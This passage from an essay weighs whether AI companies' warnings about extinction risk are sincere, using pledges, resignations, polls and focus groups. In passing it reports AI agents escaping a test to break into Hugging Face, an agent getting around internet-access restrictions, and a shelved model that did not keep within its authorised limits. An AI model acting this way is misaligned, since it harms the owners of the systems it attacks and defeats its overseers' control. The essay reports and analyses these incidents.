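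If he is right about the movement, agreement among its members is much weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI threatens human survival, and that an expert is three times as likely to warn of the threat if it is real as if it isn't. One warning should raise her estimate to 25%. Three warnings from experts who reached their views separately should raise it to 75%. But if the second and third experts copied their opinion from the first, her estimate should stay at 25%, however many others do the same.

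Mother Jones gives this some support. It describes AI safety as a small world, and two of the three alarmed experts quoted at the start of its article are married to each other. Karpf's point is less convincing for Hinton, Bengio and the researchers in the survey, most of whom came to the question through ordinary academic careers. Even they read many of the same papers, so several warnings should count for more than one independent warning but less than their full number.

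Karpf's point applies only to claims that members of the movement ask others to take on trust. Breakthrough Journal challenges their arguments instead. It argues that OpenAI's agents, in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, were using tactics that training had rewarded, and that they had been given impossible tasks in a badly secured test with the usual safeguards switched off. On this view, the attack is evidence of poor engineering, not of the beginning of a machine uprising.

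Readers don't have to rely on OpenAI alone for the basic facts. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI didn't notice the attack until Hugging Face told it. A company trying to advertise its agents' power would be unlikely to choose an accident it had failed to detect.

### Pledges to pause

In the November 2025 interview, Amodei answered the accusation of "safety theater" by saying that people could already verify some of Anthropic's claims and would have to wait to check others. Listeners can already check whether Anthropic keeps its promises.

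In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. According to AFP, the new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The *AI Safety Index* reported in July that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to stop on their own as their models approached danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute that publishes the index has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, though anyone can compare the companies' old and new policies.

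Dropping its 2023 pledge doesn't show that Anthropic stopped caring about safety, or never cared. If one careful laboratory stops and the others carry on, the least careful may reach the most powerful AI first. A company that feared AI could drop its pledge for that reason, and so could a company that feared losing customers. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge. It dropped the pledge when keeping it might soon have become expensive, in the same month that it raised $30 billion from investors.

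People who relied on the pledge to predict Anthropic's conduct now have good reason to discount the next one. No court or regulator could have enforced it, so the promise was always weak evidence of what the company would do. This part of the record supports Karpf's prediction that AI executives will abandon any promise once it becomes inconvenient.

The companies also risked little when they called in June for a slowdown. The *AI Safety Index* notes that the slowdown would take effect only if several well-funded companies in different countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to go first or specified what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A company that feared being overtaken by careless rivals could reasonably set those conditions, but a company that never wanted to stop could also set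 them with little risk of having to do so.

To tell the two apart, a listener can look at whether a company works to bring the conditions about. Anthropic has made a start by letting in outside inspectors. Four researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks there. They reported on 5 November that AI development at the company was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. However, Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it could help competitors. That may well be true, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of data they can't see. Mother Jones adds that METR depends on the company's cooperation for its access. Anthropic has also promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's, which would be more useful if they were free to publish what they found.

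According to Mowshowitz, the S-1 said Anthropic would not slow down alone. If Anthropic's voluntary delay in training its next model is genuine, the company is going further than the S-1 said it would.

Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. That seems low for a company that talks about extinction, but the percentage alone can't show how seriously Anthropic takes the problem, because some safety research needs more people or better ideas rather than more computing power.

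Anthropic clearly gave up money for another stated principle when it refused the Pentagon's demand to use its models without restrictions and lost the contract. Its objections concerned autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, so the refusal is weak evidence of whether it fears that AI could cause human extinction. But it does show that the company will sometimes keep to a limit even when doing so loses it money.

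### OpenAI's pauses and a shelved model

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In late September it said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. Within days, news came that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

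Pausing sets a company back when its competitors keep working. But OpenAI's August pause came after the attack on Hugging Face, and its September pause came after a second containment failure. A company unconcerned about human extinction might also have paused, to find the fault before its agents broke into someone else's computers and got it sued. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI took its security failures seriously, but weak evidence that it shares the fear of extinction.

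OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain by outside pressure alone. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests, and outsiders hadn't seen the results, so they could not have cited them to demand that it hold the model back. It also had much more to lose by withholding this model than it did with GPT-2. But another accident so soon after the summer would have been disastrous for a company preparing to go public, and OpenAI could keep selling its existing models. It may have been as worried about a scandal as about the risk to humanity.

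The test results also come from OpenAI itself, and calling a model too dangerous to release attracts publicity. If OpenAI releases a barely altered version as soon as the attention fades, publicity will seem a more plausible motive. If it lets outsiders repeat the tests and withholds the model until they are satisfied, the decision will be much stronger evidence of concern.

### Coxon's resignation

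In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

Alexander says that Coxon likely gave up millions of dollars in equity. Karpf expected him to find another well-paid job in AI safety within a week. Both could be right. The cost to Coxon is the difference between what he left behind and what he can earn elsewhere, and a good salary would take many years to replace millions of dollars in equity. He left about two months before the company went public, and no accident or regulator forced him out. If he lost the equity, his resignation was a costly signal in the full sense.

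Coxon's willingness to lose money makes it very unlikely that he was lying about his beliefs, but it doesn't make him a better forecaster. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, sensibly separates Coxon's testimony from his forecast. Coxon had spent about three years at the two companies, most of it at OpenAI, so he could testify to what people there thought, but he had no comparable experience to support a forecast of human extinction.

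His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, soon backed up his account. Hubinger agreed that people at the company believed AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", which was awkward for a senior employee to say when the company was about to sell shares. He kept his job and presumably his equity, but that is little reason to doubt him, because he may expect to do more good by staying.

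Both men's statements make it harder to believe that Anthropic's staff invented the danger to sell a product, but they don't otherwise improve the company's credibility much. Coxon left because he believed in the danger and thought Anthropic was making it worse, and the sales pitch investors heard in November was that Anthropic could be trusted to handle it.

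## How the public hears AI companies' warnings

Investors read Anthropic's filing, and people in the industry could weigh what Coxon gave up, but most Americans know the warnings only from the news. On 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* reported that 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, as some of those leaders had warned.

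The two shares add up to 147%, so at least 47% of adults both distrust the leaders and worry about human survival. That is more than six in ten of those who distrust them. Either these people's worry came from a source other than the leaders, or the kind of distrust they reported doesn't make a warning less believable.

### Four polls in one month

Three other September polls found similar combinations. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) describes a poll that the London firm Public First conducted for Politico. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (The Straits Times) describes a poll by Reuters and Ipsos, and *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) presents the network's own poll. Each poll had between 1,277 and 2,064 participants and a margin of error of two to three points.

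| Poll | Views on AI | Views on the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | 63% see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About half think leaders who give such warnings believe them, and 26% call the warnings marketing |
| CBS News, 16–18 September | Most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most doubt that the companies will manage AI responsibly |
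| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September | 39% think AI is having a negative effect on society, and 11% a positive one | 73% worry that companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | 73% are concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 74% have little or no trust in the leaders |

Quinnipiac's question about survival is easy to say yes to, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" cause it. Politico asked participants how large the risk was, and 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. Even on this more specific question, a little over a third of Americans rated the danger significant or worse.

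The question about trust is vaguer. A woman might distrust Sam Altman because she thinks he lies, thinks he is careless, or expects to lose her job to his products. Only the first is a direct reason to doubt his warnings. If she thinks he is careless, she should be more afraid of AI, because he is one of the people building it.

Suppose a listener thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if AI companies are careful and a 30% chance if they are not. If she is 90% sure that they are careful, she should put the overall chance at 7.5%. If she is only 25% sure, she should put it at about 24%. Her distrust of the companies roughly triples her estimate of the danger, even if she believes nothing their executives say.

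Many people's fear of AI may be partly a fear of whoever controls it, and much of the polling fits this. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% were worried about what companies had failed to do. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

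### Whether people think the leaders mean it

In Politico's poll, about half of the participants said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% said the leaders were marketing their products by making them seem more powerful or important, leaving roughly a quarter who chose neither.

If Politico's and Quinnipiac's samples both represent the public fairly, at least about a quarter of adults must believe AI company leaders are sincere and still not trust them. People can believe that a leader truly fears the technology he is building and think less of him for building it.

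The survey's timing may have made people more charitable. Public First began it the day after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and days after Coxon made the news by resigning and, it seemed, giving up a fortune. In a week without this news, more people might have suspected marketing.

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concludes from the poll that the public largely accepts what AI leaders say and that those who doubt their sincerity are a loud minority. He is right about the minority. But people can agree with a warning without having learned anything from it, and the pollsters didn't ask participants why they thought AI was dangerous. Some may have thought the leaders were sincere but mistaken, or that they were selling something and AI was dangerous anyway.

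Americans also seem to think AI companies have several motives at once. In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults what the companies were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. They answered yes or no to each of four possible aims.

| Aim | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give themselves more power | 78% | 83% | 75% |
| Replace human workers | 78% | 83% | 71% |
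| Make scientific and medical advances | 71% | 70% | 79% |
| Make tasks easier for people | 68% | 65% | 76% |

At least 49% of respondents must have said that companies promote AI both to gain more power and to advance science and medicine. The question didn't cover why companies warn about AI, but the result suggests that a large part of the public already assumes mixed motives. Democrats and Republicans were only eight points apart on whether the companies wanted more power, whereas opponents of the Iraq war were 39 points more likely than its supporters to think that President Bush had a hidden motive. Ordinary political disagreement therefore can't explain most of the suspicion of AI companies.

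Commentators also tend to attribute several motives at once. Axios quoted Steve Dowling, a former technology executive who co-hosts a podcast on communication, as saying that chief executives' frightening talk was part fundraising, part justifying their existence, part seeking attention and "probably a little part ego, too". Axios added that the executives could also simply be honest, which would not rule out the other motives.

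Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes why the companies struggle to sound sincere. When they say that today's AI will transform people's lives, many people see little sign of it in their own experience. When they say that tomorrow's could be catastrophic, people ask why they are racing to build it. The cigarette maker that advertised its cancer donations had the same problem, because its main business seemed to contradict its message. The AI companies can answer that someone less careful would otherwise build it, but listeners have to trust that these companies are more careful. Even so, about twice as many people in Politico's poll thought the leaders were sincere as thought they were marketing.

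### The Engagious focus groups

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a summary by the research firm Engagious, offers some evidence on what persuades people who don't trust the executives. It covers two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to a message to show how they feel about each part of it.

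According to the July script, people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the reference to the three men with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test that July and broken into Hugging Face.

Most of the August participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the new account had a sizable persuasive effect on both liberals and conservatives, and that dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

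This is roughly what we would expect if conservatives were discounting testimony. In the July script, the reason given for accepting the conclusion was that three rich men in the business had reached it. The August script described something that had happened, and believing that Altman would say anything to raise money gives a listener no reason to doubt that Hugging Face was attacked.

But the groups are weak evidence for it. Focus groups are small, and Engagious did not randomly assign people to hear one script or the other. The July and August participants may have differed, and the news they were hearing had changed. The August script also differed in other ways. It admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had been poorly received, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Either change could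 have made the whole message more convincing. Engagious gives no figure for the size of the effect. Its summary also recommends the August sequence as a compelling case for safety rules, so it had some incentive to notice signs that the sequence worked.

Even a perfectly run comparison of these two scripts would not show what role distrust played. A break-in makes a better story than a list of names, and it might have won even if conservatives had admired the people on the list. To find out whether the executives were the problem, Engagious would have needed a third script in which someone with nothing to sell gave the same warning.

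The participants may also have concluded too much from the attack, which is better evidence of poor security than of a threat to humanity. Engagious describes the attack as science fiction becoming reality, and participants brought up films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A vivid case can lead people to discount a warning too little, while dislike of the speaker can have the opposite effect.

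The warnings hardly affected support for policy. In July, participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The August list included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a switch to turn AI off in a crisis. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy, while some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules. One woman asked who was "regulating the regulators".

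In national polls, people are similarly willing to back what AI executives ask for without trusting the executives. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose slowing down while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% held that view. People can judge a slowdown on its merits, and many may have wanted one before Amodei did.

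### Incidents, experts or the companies

If people who distrust AI executives still believe AI is dangerous, they may have learned it from incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. If so, concern should have risen after the summer of 2026, and people who have heard of the attack should be more worried than those who have not.

The belief is older than that. Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults in which 61% said that AI could threaten the future of civilisation. The poll dates from May 2023, three years before the attack and about two weeks before Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the statement on extinction. Android Central reported another earlier survey, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. These questions differ from Politico's, so the results can't establish a trend, but they do show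 that a majority of Americans were telling pollsters they were afraid before the events of 2026.

There is also little sign of a jump since then. The share of people in Reuters/Ipsos polls who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change small enough to be chance. Quinnipiac found that expectations of harm and benefit from AI in daily life had barely changed since March. Incidents may have made worried people more worried, which these questions would not show.

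People may instead be listening to experts who have no AI company to promote. If so, concern should be highest among those who trust scientists, and it should continue even if the companies stopped giving warnings. The 2023 poll fits this explanation because it came in the same month that Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google made headlines. The party differences partly fit too. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, and American surveys have usually found more trust among Democrats. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats thought the risks of AI were very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

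But President Trump had been dismissing the danger, and Republicans may have been following him instead of doubting scientists. The gap was also much smaller in Politico's poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. The two groups were equally likely to think that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity.

People may instead believe the companies. Some 69% of participants in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. A distrusted speaker can persuade people when he seems to be speaking against his own interests, as the convicted criminal did when he argued for stronger courts. A chief executive who says his product might kill everybody will also seem to be speaking against his interests, except to the 26% who think the warning is advertising.

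If this explanation is right, people who think the leaders are sincere will see more danger than people who call the warnings marketing. Politico asked the same participants both questions, so Public First could check this. The result would still be hard to interpret, because people who already fear AI will more easily believe that Amodei fears it too. Opinions about the Iraq war and about Bush's motives were hard to separate in the same way.

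Engagious's participants mentioned films, which suggests that many people may have formed the belief without any of these sources. Americans have been watching films about machines turning on their makers for more than half a century. If the belief comes from films, it should be about as common among people who ignore AI news as among people who follow it, and executives' warnings mostly remind people of something they already half believed. The 2023 figure makes this explanation at least as plausible as persuasion by the companies.

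A randomised experiment could isolate the effect of a speaker's motive, which the polls can't. Three groups would read the same warning about the same model, attributed to a chief executive about to sell shares, to the same executive with no mention of shares, or to an academic without ties to the industry. A fourth group would read about an incident and see no warning. Participants would estimate the danger before and after reading, and those who read a warning would separately say whether they thought the speaker sincere. If participants discount as they should, learning of the share sale will make them think the executive less sincere and rely less on claims that only his company can confirm, but it won't change their view of a documented incident.

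### Results and advertising

In August 2026 Amodei argued that distrust of companies and government goes back decades, and that results, not advertising, will repair it. He has a reason to prefer this account, since it means his industry inherited a problem that others created, but anyone can check this claim about the public.

Long-standing distrust can't explain the recent change in opinion about AI. Trust in the federal government had already collapsed by 1974, but Semafor reports that in polling by Bentley University and Gallup, the share of adults who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, after two years in which attitudes had been improving. Only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Lack of familiarity is a poor explanation too. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 72% of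 adults had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, so opinion soured while more people were trying the technology.

Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology* puts more of the blame on the industry. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head, had complained that "doomers" were turning people against AI. Futurism replies that many of the people talking about extinction run AI companies, and that the public is also reacting to harm it can already see, such as scams, lost jobs and pollution from data centres. If that is right, some of the industry's bad reputation comes from its own warnings. A leader who believed the warnings would have to accept that damage, but one who mainly wanted to impress investors might accept it too.

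Amodei's view of advertising is better supported. Engagious also tested a script that promised rapid gains in health, food production and the economy, and participants didn't believe many of its claims. They would presumably believe in a cure for a disease once patients began to recover.

A cure would show that AI is useful, but not that its makers tell the truth about its dangers. Even a long run without accidents would be weak evidence that they are careful. The woman who was 25% sure that the companies were careful should become only about 31% sure if no catastrophe happens, because careless companies would usually have avoided one too. She would learn more from safety claims that outsiders had checked, including some that turned out to embarrass the company, and the 86% who want independent standards seem to want something close to that.
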